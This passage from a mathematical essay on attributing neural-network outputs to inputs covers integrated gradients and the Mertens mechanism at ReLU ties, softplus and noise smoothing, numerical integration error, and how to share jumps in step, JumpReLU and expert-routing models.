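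The Mertens mechanism gives the same result, because $(X_3+X_4)/2$ is also standard Cauchy. The three terms therefore have the same distribution after the random step, and each is the largest with probability $1/3$. When the third term is the largest, goods 3 and 4 each have slope $1/2$, so each receives $1/6$.

Now use independent standard normal variables $Z_j$ for the step. The third term changes by $Y=(Z_3+Z_4)/2$, which has variance $1/2$ instead of 1. It is the largest if $Y-Z_1$ and $Y-Z_2$ are both positive. Each difference has variance $3/2$, and their covariance is the variance of $Y$, $1/2$, so their correlation is $1/3$. The formula that gave the shares for three kinds of glove then gives

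$$P(Y\text{ is the largest})=\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13\approx0.304 .$$

Goods 3 and 4 get half of this each. The shares are about $(0.348,\,0.348,\,0.152,\,0.152)$.

Splitting one good in two thus reduces its share from 0.333 to 0.304 and raises the other two shares, although the cost of every bundle is the same. The effect grows as the good is split into more parts. If the third term is the average of $n$ goods, the correlation is $1/(n+1)$.

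| Number of parts | Combined share, normal directions | Combined share, Cauchy directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.333 |
| Very many | close to 0.250 | 0.333 |

The normal average concentrates near zero as $n$ grows, so in the limit the third term is the largest only when $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are both negative. For some distributions with heavier tails than the Cauchy distribution, averages spread out instead, and the combined share would rise towards $1/2$.

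### What the theorem implies for ReLU networks

The extension to all piecewise linear functions that vanish at zero covers networks whose output can fall. Other baselines need only the repairs that Lundstrom and colleagues used for smooth networks. In the network's original coordinates, the Mertens mechanism becomes

$$M_i(x,x',F)=(x_i-x_i')\;\mathbb E\int_0^1 dF\bigl(x'+t(x-x');\;(x-x')*X;\;e_i\bigr)\,dt .$$

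This is integrated gradients, except that where the gradient does not exist, the formula uses the gradient an infinitesimal random step away. Affine scale invariance, an axiom Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use in one of their characterisations, requires attributions to stay the same when an input's scale is shifted, reflected or given a new unit. Any rule for networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling that satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity and consistency must therefore be $M$.

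For the two-pixel pooling window, the shares are $(0.3,0.3)$, the same as when a library averages over tied entries. The two methods can differ when three entries tie. Suppose a filter averages neighbouring pairs in a row of four pixels, and a pooling layer takes the largest of the three averages:

$$F(x)=\max\Bigl(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2},\;\frac{x_2+x_3}{2},\;\frac{x_3+x_4}{2}\Bigr).$$

With a black baseline and the uniform input $(1,1,1,1)$, all three averages tie along the whole path. After a random step, the middle average is the largest exactly when $X_3>X_1$ and $X_2>X_4$, which has probability $1/4$. By symmetry, each outer average is the largest with probability $3/8$. Each pixel gets half the total probability of the averages that include it.

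| Rule at the tie | Shares of the four pixels |
|---|---|
| Mertens mechanism | $(3/16,\;5/16,\;5/16,\;3/16)$ |
| Average over tied entries | $(1/6,\;1/3,\;1/3,\;1/6)$ |
| Shortest vector in the Clarke subdifferential | $(1/4,\;1/4,\;1/4,\;1/4)$ |
| First tied entry | $(1/2,\;1/2,\;0,\;0)$ |

All four rows satisfy completeness, and all but the last are symmetric between left and right. Haimanko's theorem implies that a rule that gives any of the last three rows violates at least one of the five axioms somewhere in the class.

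Under the mechanism, the shares can still jump at a tie. For $|x_1-x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the shares are $(0,0)$, halfway between the limits from the two sides.

A network with a sigmoid or softmax output is outside the class because it is not piecewise linear. If the rule covers such networks and satisfies the same axioms on them, the following argument, which is not in Haimanko's paper, still determines the shares. Let $F(x)=s(f(x))$, where $f$ is piecewise linear with Lipschitz constant $K$ and $s$ is the sigmoid. Choose a piecewise linear function $s_n$ whose slope stays within $\varepsilon$ of the slope of $s$. Then $s_n(f(x))$ is piecewise linear, so its shares are known. The difference $F(x)-s_n(f(x))$ changes at rate at most $\varepsilon K$ in each coordinate, so by positivity, linearity, dummy and completeness, the $i$th shares of the two functions differ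 by at most $\varepsilon K|x_i-x_i'|$. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero gives the shares of $F$. For softmax, the same argument works with a piecewise linear approximation in several variables.

The argument fails if a ReLU or a maximum comes after a smooth layer, because approximating the smooth layer moves the kink. Between the kink's old and new positions, the slopes of the exact and approximated networks differ by a fixed amount, however good the approximation is. When such a network has a tie along the path, the formula for $M$ may still give shares, but Haimanko's theorem does not establish that they are unique.

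Another limit is that Haimanko's axioms apply to a rule for functions of any number of variables, and de Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence of them. Someone who only explains networks with 784 inputs may see no reason to compare them with networks with 785. Without that comparison, normal directions are also possible, since they satisfy all the axioms except consistency.

Work on integrated gradients has not used these results. Neither the 2022 paper by Lundstrom and colleagues nor the 2023 paper by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cites Haimanko, although the 2023 paper does cite a 2005 characterisation by Yves Sprumont based on merging and splitting agents. No later attribution paper seems to apply Haimanko's theorem, but a search for one cannot be exhaustive.

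### Consistency as a demand on explanations

In cost sharing, consistency protects against manipulation. With normal directions, a customer in the four-good example could lower the bill by ordering under two names. A similar problem arises for networks because whoever prepares the data decides how many inputs there are. A lender's model might take total income as one input, or take wages and other income separately and immediately add them. The two models make the same predictions. If both kinds of income increase from the baseline, consistency requires them to split total income's share in proportion to their increases, and every other input to keep its share.

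Image resolution is a similar choice. Suppose three pixels tie in a pooling window, and the file stores one of them as four smaller pixels that the network first averages. Under consistency, the four together still get $1/3$ of the output. With normal directions they would get 0.282, and the other two pixels would gain the difference only because of the file format. We can subdivide inputs like these without changing what the model measures, so it is reasonable to require consistency for them.

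The case is weaker for inputs that are either present or absent. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which whole inputs change, violates consistency even on a single ReLU. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(\tfrac12,1)$. The output depends only on the sum and rises by $\tfrac12$. Whichever input changes last gets the whole increase, so the Shapley-Shubik shares are $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, although the second input contributes twice as much to the sum. Integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac16,\tfrac13)$. Someone who thinks of features as indivisible may well prefer equal shares here, and would then reject consistency and every rule that satisfies it.

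Sarpong and Commey write that in integrated gradients, the baseline and the straight line replace the population of players in a cooperative game. At a tie, the line alone does not determine the shares. Consistency restores the population by treating each input as a mass of identical units that can be regrouped at will.

Some authors question even proportionality, the special case in which all the inputs enter through a single sum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems more sensible for dividing the return on pooled investments than for explaining a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) reports an objection by Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin that the condition is not very natural, because it applies only to some pairs of initial and final values. It characterises the Aumann-Shapley method without the condition, but only for multilinear functions, which have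 no kinks. Consistency also does not cover every change in the inputs. If $x_1$ rises by 1 while $x_2$ falls by 1, their sum does not change, so there is no merged input with a positive demand to compare them with.

Proportionality alone does not single out the Cauchy law. If the output depends only on the sum of inputs that all increase, the path crosses each kink and never runs along one, so the law of directions does not affect the shares, and normally distributed directions also satisfy proportionality. Haimanko's theorem needs the stronger requirement that merging some of the inputs leaves the shares of the rest unchanged.

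That requirement also matters for networks in which no two inputs enter only through their sum, which includes most trained networks, because additivity and monotonicity link their shares to those of simpler functions to which consistency applies. A critic can therefore accept consistency wherever it applies directly and still question whether it should decide a tie between unrelated features. The answer matters more for some ties than for others. Normal and Cauchy directions agree when only two pieces meet along the path. With three or more pieces they can disagree, by about 0.03 in the four-input example, whereas the path-method axioms alone allow the first input's share to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

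## Smoothing the function and taking the limit

Another way to get shares at a tie is to smooth the function's kinks, apply integrated gradients to the smooth function, and take the limit as the smoothing goes to zero. If the path only crosses kinks, every smoothing method gives the ordinary integrated-gradients shares in the limit, as long as the smooth gradients have a common bound and converge to the true gradient away from the kinks. If the path runs along a kink, different methods can give different limits. One common method, replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve, can even give different limits for two programs that compute the same function.

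### Replacing each ReLU with a softplus

The softplus function

$$s_\alpha(z)=\frac{\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha}$$

is a smooth version of ReLU. Its slope climbs from 0 to 1 around $z=0$, over an interval whose width is proportional to $1/\alpha$, and it exceeds ReLU by at most $(\ln 2)/\alpha$. The number $\alpha$ is its sharpness.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn took any network $F$ built from real-analytic layers and ReLUs, and replaced every ReLU with $s_\alpha$ to get an analytic network $F_\alpha$. They showed that $F_\alpha$ converges uniformly to $F$ as $\alpha$ grows. That alone gives no control over the shares, as the example $\tfrac1n\sin(n(x_1-x_2))$ showed, so they also had to prove something about the gradients. Their result has two parts:

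1. The box has an open subset $U$ of full volume such that, near each point of $U$, $F$ coincides with an analytic function, and at the point itself $\nabla F_\alpha$ converges to $\nabla F$.
2. If the straight line $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$ is in $U$ at almost every time $t$, then

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\mathrm{IG}(x,x',F_\alpha)=\mathrm{IG}(x,x',F).$$

The proof of the first part goes through the layers in order. Where a ReLU's input is positive, the slope of the softplus tends to 1, and where the input is negative, the slope tends to 0. Where the input is zero on a whole neighbourhood, the slope may tend to neither, but it multiplies a gradient that tends to zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude from $U$ the remaining points, where the input is zero but not throughout any neighbourhood. These points have zero volume because the zeros of a nonzero analytic function have zero volume.

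The second part relies on the fact that the slope of a softplus never exceeds 1. The gradients of all the networks $F_\alpha$ with large $\alpha$ therefore have a common bound, and the dominated convergence theorem justifies taking the limit inside the integral.

The theorem does not cover paths that run along kinks, because such a path is outside $U$ for a positive length of time. The smooth shares still exist for these paths at every sharpness, so their limit might serve as a definition.

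### Counting the same input twice

The calculations under this heading are derivations, not published results. Write the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do. Its softplus version is

$$s_\alpha(x_1-x_2)+x_2=\frac{\ln(e^{\alpha x_1}+e^{\alpha x_2})}{\alpha}.$$

The two exponentials are equal on the diagonal, so the gradient there is $(1/2,1/2)$. The shares from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ are therefore $(1/2,1/2)$ for every $\alpha$, and so is their limit.

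Now write the same function as $\max(\max(x_1,x_1),x_2)$. Replacing both maxima gives

$$\frac{\ln(2e^{\alpha x_1}+e^{\alpha x_2})}{\alpha},$$

whose gradient on the diagonal is $(2/3,1/3)$. The shares are therefore $(2/3,1/3)$ at every sharpness. The limit violates implementation invariance, because the two programs compute the same function.

The smoothing error shrinks as $\alpha$ grows, but its effect on the shares does not. The inner maximum returns $x_1+(\ln2)/\alpha$ instead of $x_1$. This error and the width of the interval in which the outer softplus changes slope are both proportional to $1/\alpha$, so the error always moves the outer softplus to the point on its curve where the slope is $2/3$.

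For the same reason, the softplus limit exists for every piecewise linear network, even at a tie. If a ReLU's input is zero at some point of the path, its input in the smoothed network is proportional to $1/\alpha$ there, plus an error that vanishes faster, so its slope converges to a constant. All other slopes tend to 0 or 1. The constant depends on the program. If a program lists $x_1$ $m$ times and $x_2$ $k$ times, the first share is $m/(m+k)$, so we can get any rational split strictly between $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$.

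Repeated inputs also occur without anyone writing $\max(x_1,x_1)$. Suppose two pooling windows overlap, and another maximum follows:

$$\max\bigl(\max(x_1,x_2),\,\max(x_2,x_3)\bigr).$$

This is the maximum of three pixels, but the middle one enters twice. If all three rise together from 0 to 1, the softplus shares are $(1/4,1/2,1/4)$. A single window over the same pixels would give $1/3$ to each.

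Composing a ReLU with itself has a similar effect. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(z))$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, but its softplus version is $\ln(2+e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$, which has slope $1/3$ at zero instead of $1/2$. Subtracting the single ReLU from the composed one gives a program for the zero function whose softplus version has slope $-1/6$ at zero. We can add this program to any network to change the shares without changing the output.

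| Program | Function | Softplus shares from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | $(1/2,\,1/2)$ |
| $\max(\max(x_1,x_1),x_2)$ | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | $(2/3,\,1/3)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))+x_2$ | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | $(1/3,\,2/3)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ | $x_2$ | $(-1/6,\,7/6)$ |

The last row also violates dummy and non-decreasing positivity, and it shows that the set $U$ in the softplus theorem depends on the program. The function $x_2$ has no kinks, but for this program the smooth gradients on the diagonal do not converge to $(0,1)$, so the diagonal can't belong to $U$.

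Softplus does correct one of the errors of automatic differentiation. The program $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_2$ still computes $x_1$ after smoothing, because $s_\alpha(z)-s_\alpha(-z)=z$ exactly. The smoothed program therefore gives the correct shares $(1,0)$, whereas the library returned $(0,1)$.

### Averaging over random noise

These problems arise because softplus smooths the parts of a program separately. We can instead smooth the finished function, by averaging its values at randomly displaced points:

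$$F_\sigma(y)=\mathbb E\,F(y+\sigma Z).$$

Here $Z$ is a random vector with a probability density, and $\sigma$ controls the size of the noise. The definition uses only the values of $F$, so two programs that compute the same function have the same $F_\sigma$, and the limit satisfies implementation invariance.

To find the limit, suppose $F$ is piecewise linear. The noise lands on a kink with probability zero, so $\nabla F_\sigma(y)$ is the average of $\nabla F(y+\sigma Z)$. For small $\sigma$, the point $y+\sigma Z$ lies in the piece that one enters by leaving $y$ in direction $Z$. Its gradient has the coordinates $dF(y;Z;e_i)$, in the notation for second directional derivatives. Since the gradients are bounded, letting $\sigma$ go to zero gives

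$$\lim_{\sigma\to0}\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x',F_\sigma)=(x_i-x_i')\;\mathbb E\int_0^1dF\bigl(\gamma(t);\,Z;\,e_i\bigr)\,dt .$$

The limit does not depend on the size of the noise, but it does depend on its distribution, which determines the distribution of the direction from which the path approaches the kink. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the share of $x_1$ is the probability that $Z_1>Z_2$. If the noise is equally likely to point in any direction and its opposite, the shares are $(1/2,1/2)$, even for the program that lists $x_1$ twice. Noise without this symmetry can give any other split.

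The formula becomes the Mertens mechanism if $Z_j=(x_j-x_j')X_j$, where the $X_j$ are independent standard Cauchy variables. Cauchy variables have no mean, so the average that defines $F_\sigma$ may not exist. The average of $F(y+\sigma Z)-F(\sigma Z)$ does exist, because a Lipschitz function changes by a bounded amount between these two points, and this average has the gradient we need. The Mertens mechanism is therefore also a limit of smoothed integrated gradients, with Cauchy noise.

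Scaling the noise by $x_j-x_j'$ keeps the shares from depending on the units of the coordinates. For example, $\max(x_1,x_2,x_3/10)$ with baseline zero and input $(1,1,10)$ is the maximum of three equal inputs, except that the third is in a different unit. If all three coordinates receive normal noise of the same size, the noise in the third term is ten times smaller than in the others. The third term is then the largest with probability of only about 0.25, so the third share falls from $1/3$ to about 0.25. Scaling also adds no noise to coordinates that are the same in the baseline and the input, which is correct because, under the axioms, the values of $F$ outside the box between baseline and input do not affect the shares.

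SmoothGrad, a 2017 method, averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of an input. This average estimates the gradient of $F_\sigma$, so integrating it along the path and shrinking the noise gives the limit above. In practice, one can add the same small random vector to the baseline and the input, compute integrated gradients between the two displaced points, and average the results over several draws. For a piecewise linear network, a displaced line runs along a kink with probability zero, so the derivative values the library assigns at kinks don't affect the result. The shares add up to the average change in output between the displaced endpoints, which approaches $F(x)-F(x')$ as the noise shrinks.

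### Averaging over paths on a grid

Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019), in *A generalization of the Aumann-Shapley value for risk capital allocation problems*, averaged over paths close to the diagonal instead of smoothing the function. They consider a bank or insurer that must hold capital against the combined losses of its divisions and wants to charge each division for part of it. Let $r(\lambda)$ be the capital required if each division $i$ kept a fraction $\lambda_i$ of its risk. For the risk measures they consider, $r$ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it can have a kink along the whole diagonal from $\lambda = (0, \dots, 0)$ to $\lambda = (1, \dots, 1)$.

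One of their examples has two divisions and three possible states of the world.

| State | Probability | Loss of division 1 | Loss of division 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 45% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The required capital is the expected shortfall at the 90 per cent level, which is the average loss in the worst 10 per cent of cases. State A makes up half of these cases. The other half comes from a state with a total loss of 4, which can be either B or C, so the capital is $(6+4)/2=5$. The divisions' average losses in the worst cases are 1 and 4 if we use B, and 2 and 3 if we use C. These two pairs are the gradients of $r$ on the two sides of the diagonal, so the Aumann-Shapley value does not exist.

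Boonen and colleagues split each division's participation into $n$ steps of size $1/n$. A path raises one division at a time by one step until all participate fully. For each path, they charge every increase in capital to the division that moved, then average the charges over all paths. With $n=1$ this is the Shapley value, which in the example is $(2.5,\,2.5)$. With $n=2$ there are six paths, and averaging their charges by hand gives about $(2.33,\,2.67)$. As $n$ goes to infinity, the average charges converge to $(1.5,\,3.5)$, halfway between the two gradients.

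The limit exists because most paths stay close to the diagonal without running along it. A random path shuffles $n$ steps from each division, so it typically strays from the diagonal by about $1/\sqrt n$, which is small but much larger than a single step. For large $n$ it therefore spends almost all its time inside the linear pieces around the diagonal. Its deviations are equally likely in every direction perpendicular to the diagonal. If $g_m$ is the gradient of the $m$th piece that meets the diagonal, division $i$ pays

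$$\sum_m\phi_m\,g_{m,i},$$

where $\phi_m$ is the fraction of these directions that lead into the piece.

Boonen and colleagues call the result the *Weighted Aumann-Shapley value*. They proved that it equals the Aumann-Shapley value whenever $r$ is differentiable at full participation. Otherwise it is a weighted average of the Aumann-Shapley values of nearby differentiable problems, each of which uses one of the gradients $g_m$. They also established four properties:

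- Stability: no combination of divisions or fractions of divisions pays more than the capital it would need alone.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss $c$ to one division raises its charge by $c$ and leaves the other charges unchanged.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all losses by $c>0$ multiplies all charges by $c$.
- Monotonicity: no charge is negative if the capital never falls when participation rises.

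These four properties do not uniquely determine the rule, because the Mertens mechanism also has them. Both rules average the gradients of the pieces that meet the diagonal. Boonen and colleagues' formula for their rule differs from Mertens's only in the random direction, which is uniformly distributed on a sphere in their formula and has independent Cauchy coordinates in Mertens's. They note that the two values are not always the same.

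When only two pieces meet, both rules give the midpoint of the two gradients, which is $(1/2,1/2)$ for $\max(x_1,x_2)$. They also agree in an example with three divisions, where four pieces meet on the diagonal.

| Participation just off the diagonal | Gradient | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1>\lambda_2>\lambda_3$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $1/6$ |
| $\lambda_3>\lambda_2>\lambda_1$ | $(0,0,1)$ | $1/6$ |
| $\lambda_2$ is the largest | $(0,1,0)$ | $1/3$ |
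| $\lambda_2$ is the smallest | $(1,-1,1)$ | $1/3$ |

Boonen and colleagues obtain the charges $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$. The Mertens mechanism gives the same weights because each piece depends only on the order of the coordinates, and independent variables with the same continuous distribution are equally likely to fall in any order.

The rules differ when a piece depends on an average of several coordinates. A vector of independent normal coordinates also has a uniformly distributed direction, so the Weighted Aumann-Shapley value is the rule with normal directions from the previous section and therefore violates consistency.

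This limit exists, although the asymptotic value of a three-glove market does not, because the grid gives every division the same number of steps, as if each kind of glove had equally many owners. If one division's grid were always twice as fine as the others', the limit could be different.

### Numerical error at kinks

Smoothing has a second use, which is to make the integral easier to compute when the path only crosses kinks. Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a standard bound for such a sum. On a straight segment with displacement $\Delta$, the error in the total change is at most

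$$\frac{L\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2m},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient along the segment. Like the earlier bound on how much shares can differ between nearby inputs, it does not apply when the path meets a kink.

The sum still converges. Let $V_i$ be the total amount by which $\partial_iF$ goes up and down along the path. Each of the $m$ points represents an interval of length $1/m$, and its error is at most the range of $\partial_iF$ on that interval times its length, so the error of the $i$th share is at most $|x_i-x_i'|V_i/m$. For a piecewise linear network, $V_i$ is the sum of the sizes of the jumps in $\partial_iF$. More refined rules lose their advantage when the gradient has jumps. For example, the error of the midpoint rule usually falls like $1/m^2$ for a smooth function, but only like $1/m$ for one with such jumps.

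A path can cross many kinks. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that in randomly initialised ReLU networks with a single input, the expected number of breakpoints divided by the number of neurons tends to 1 as the layers widen. A network restricted to a line also has a single input, the time $t$. Trained weights are not random, and only breakpoints between $t=0$ and $t=1$ count, but a large network can still have far more kinks on a path than the sum has points.

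The size of the resulting error was unknown until *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* compared the sums with exact values. It used the number of points that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, in practice 20 to 1,000, which is enough for the shares to add up approximately to the change in output. On the three CIFAR10 networks, the shares still had a mean relative error of 25 to 45 per cent. The original sum uses the gradient at the start of each interval. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at both ends, was more accurate with fewer points.

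The usual check on completeness can miss these numerical errors too, because errors in different coordinates can cancel in the total.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports much smaller errors for a related integral, which divides the output among pathways through the network. For 1,012 images of one class and a black baseline, the completeness error was below 1 per cent of the change in output with only 8 points, and fell quickly as points were added. Theயstudy also compared the individual contributions with their values at 512 points. At 64 points, the errors were at least two orders of magnitude smaller than a typical contribution. The second check is more informative, and anyone can repeat it by doubling the number of points and measuring how much each share changes.

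An estimator can also satisfy completeness by construction. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides the change in a transformer's output probability among its layers, with one segment of the path for each layer. The estimate for a segment equals the difference in output between its two ends, so the total is exact to machine precision even with one point per segment. This works because the segments follow one another, whereas the coordinates of an input all move at the same time, so differences in output alone cannot separate their shares.

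Exact methods avoid the sum's error. The algorithm in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* follows the line through the network layer by layer. If a ReLU's input changes linearly from $q$ to $r$ on a piece of the line, it reaches zero at a fraction $-q/(r-q)$ of the way along the piece, and the algorithm splits the piece there if this fraction lies between 0 and 1. The number of pieces can grow quickly with depth, but most ReLUs do not change state along a given line, and the method often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

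*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) combines exact and approximate integration to measure the size of a network's output over a region. Its adaptive method tests whether a box lies inside one linear piece of a ReLU network and, if so, integrates over the box exactly. A program for integrated gradients could use the same test to find which intervals of the path need more points.

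*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network instead of the integration. It replaces each ReLU in a graph neural network, which takes nodes and links as input, with the polynomial $z+\theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is a learned parameter. With $L$ such blocks, the output has degree at most $2^L$. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which chooses its points and weights to integrate polynomials exactly up to a given degree, then gives exact attributions with $2^{L-1}$ points, or 8 for four blocks. The paper reports competitive accuracy on its benchmarks. The resulting network has no kinks, so the classical uniqueness theorem applies and ties cause no difficulty, but the method cannot explain an already trained ReLU network.

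Smoothing an existing network makes the sum more accurate, but the result explains a slightly different function. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) showed that integrated gradients converges better with a less sharp softplus. For Integrated Hessians, a related method that measures interactions between inputs, it bounded the number of points needed in a one-layer network with $d$ inputs by a multiple of $d\alpha^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. When noise is used for smoothing, the bound $L$ on the smoothed network grows like $1/\sigma$, according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, so halving the noise can double the number of points the error bound requires.

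## Functions with jumps

ReLU and max pooling make a network's gradient jump, but the output stays continuous. In some other models the output itself jumps, so an arbitrarily small change in the input can change it by a fixed amount. Examples include:

- Step activations, which output 1 if their input is at least zero and 0 otherwise.
- Tree ensembles, which add up many decision trees. Each tree compares single coordinates with thresholds and outputs a constant for each combination of answers.
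- Top-$k$ expert routing, in which a small router scores many subnetworks, called experts, and the layer uses only the $k$ with the highest scores. When two scores change places, one expert replaces another and the output usually jumps.
- JumpReLU units, which output their input $z$ if it is at least a threshold $\theta>0$ and 0 otherwise. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features, often use them. So do transcoders, which imitate one layer of a model by means of such features.

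Integrated gradients satisfies completeness when its path crosses only kinks, but crossing a single jump is enough to break it. Let $F$ be 1 if $x_1+x_2\ge1$ and 0 otherwise, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The gradient is zero everywhere off the line $x_1+x_2=1$, and the path meets this line only at $t=1/2$, so both shares are 0 even though the output rises by 1.

The integral adds up the rate at which $F$ changes along the path, so it misses jumps, where $F$ has no rate of change. Evaluating the gradient at more points does not recover them. The shares therefore sum to $F(x)-F(x')$ minus the sum of the jumps along the path. The usual completeness check detects this error unless upward and downward jumps cancel, though it cannot detect a wrong choice at a tie.

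### Sharing a single jump

We can divide the missing amount by smoothing the jump and taking the limit. Suppose $g$ is a smooth function, and $F$ equals a $C^1$ function $F_-$ where $g<0$ and another $C^1$ function $F_+$ where $g\ge0$. Let $a=x-x'$. The straight line $\gamma$ crosses the surface $g=0$ once, at the point $y^*$, and the output jumps there by $J=F_+(y^*)-F_-(y^*)$.

Let $s_n$ be a smooth function that climbs from 0 to 1 in an interval of width $1/n$ around zero, and let

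$$F_n=F_-+(F_+-F_-)\,s_n(g).$$

The derivative $\partial_iF_n$ has a part that converges to $\partial_iF$ on both sides of the surface and gives the ordinary integral. The other part is $(F_+-F_-)\,s_n'(g)\,\partial_ig$, which is concentrated near the surface. Multiply it by $a_i$, integrate over time, and substitute $u=g(\gamma(t))$, so that $du=\sum_ja_j\partial_jg\,dt$. The limit is

$$J\;\frac{a_i\,\partial_ig(y^*)}{\sum_ja_j\,\partial_jg(y^*)} .$$

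This is coordinate $i$'s share of the jump. The shares add up to $J$. They depend on the surface but not on the function used to describe it, so replacing $g$ by $2g$, for example, doesn't change them. The denominator must not be zero, so the path has to cross the surface at an angle. If the path crosses several surfaces at different times, we apply the formula to each jump and add the results to the integral. For the step $x_1+x_2\ge1$, the shares are $(1/2,1/2)$.

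The formula also agrees with integrated gradients on functions that have no jumps. A non-decreasing function that starts at zero is a sum of infinitely many small steps,

$$F(y)=\int_0^{F(x)}\mathbf 1\{F(y)\ge\alpha\}\,d\alpha ,$$

a decomposition that Neyman uses for games. If $F$ is $C^1$, the step at height $\alpha$ jumps when $F(\gamma(t))=\alpha$, and coordinate $i$ gets $a_i\partial_iF$ divided by the rate of increase $\sum_ja_j\partial_jF$. Since $d\alpha$ equals that rate times $dt$, adding up the steps gives $\int_0^1a_i\,\partial_iF\,dt$, the usual share.

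### A JumpReLU unit

On the same path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, a JumpReLU unit with input $z=2x_1+x_2$ and threshold 1 has $z=3t$, so it switches on at $t=1/3$. Its gradient is $(0,0)$ before that and $(2,1)$ afterwards. Integrating the gradient gives $\tfrac23(2,1)$, and the jump of 1 is shared between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio $2:1$.

| Part | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
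| Integral | $4/3$ | $2/3$ | 2 |
| Jump | $2/3$ | $1/3$ | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If $z$ starts at zero and ends above the threshold $\theta$, the integral accounts for $z-\theta$ of the output and omits $\theta$. The omitted share is largest for units that are barely active. With a threshold of 1 and a final value of 1.1, the integral omits 91 per cent of the output.

In a sparse autoencoder, each $z$ is a linear function of the input, so on a straight line it crosses its threshold $\theta$ at most once. If $z$ goes from $z_0$ to $z_1$, any crossing happens at time $(\theta-z_0)/(z_1-z_0)$. The autoencoder multiplies each unit's output by a weight vector $d_k$ and adds the results, so the amount missing from the reconstruction is the sum of $\theta_kd_k$ over the units that switch on, minus the same sum over the units that switch off.

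In expert routing, let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the scores of two experts that change places. The jump occurs on the surface $r_B-r_A=0$, so the formula assigns it to the coordinates that changed the difference between the scores. A coordinate can receive a large share even if neither expert uses it.

Shares of a jump can also be much larger than the jump. Let $F$ be 1 if $x_1-0.99x_2\ge0.005$ and 0 otherwise. The diagonal crosses this boundary at $t=1/2$, at a very small angle, and the shares are $(100,-99)$ although the output rises by only 1. If a function has kinks but no jumps, coordinate $i$'s share has size at most $K|a_i|$, where $K$ is the function's Lipschitz constant. Functions with jumps have no Lipschitz constant, so their shares have no such bound.

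### What the axioms determine

The four axioms for path methods determine the shares of a function with kinks whenever the path only crosses the kinks. This fails for jumps, as the following rule shows. The rule starts at $(0,0)$ and raises $x_1$ by $1/n$, then $x_2$ by $1/n$, alternating until both reach 1, and it charges each change in the output to the coordinate that moved. It needs no derivatives and satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity for every function. As $n$ grows, the staircase approaches the diagonal, so for $C^1$ functions the shares converge to integrated gradients.

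For the step $x_1+x_2\ge1$, however, a single move causes the whole change. The sum reaches 1 on the $n$th move, which changes $x_2$ if $n$ is even and $x_1$ if $n$ is odd. The shares are therefore $(0,1)$ in the limit over even $n$ and $(1,0)$ in the limit over odd $n$. Weighted averages of the two limits give every split in between, and all of these rules equal integrated gradients on smooth functions.

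Consistency removes this freedom for many step functions. Suppose $F$ is 1 if $\lambda_1x_1+\dots+\lambda_kx_k\ge q$ and 0 otherwise, with a zero baseline and positive coefficients. If we rescale each good to $u_j=\lambda_jx_j$, then $F$ depends only on the sum of the $u_j$, so by consistency the rescaled goods all have the same unit price. By completeness, good $j$'s share of the cost is then $\lambda_ja_j/\sum_i\lambda_ia_i$. This is the jump formula, since $\partial_jg=\lambda_j$. The same argument divides the JumpReLU unit's output of 3 into $(2,1)$ without smoothing.

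The argument does not cover coefficients of opposite signs, because no merged good exists. Positivity does not help either. It applied to continuous networks because adding a steep linear function made the output non-decreasing, but adding a non-decreasing function cannot do this for the step $x_1-0.99x_2\ge0.005$. Starting near the boundary, we can alternately raise $x_1$ a little, which switches the output on, and $x_2$ a little, which switches it off. With small enough increases, we can repeat this as often as we like, so the sizes of the output changes add up to an unlimited total. If such an addition worked, the step would be a difference of two non-decreasing functions, and this total would be limited.

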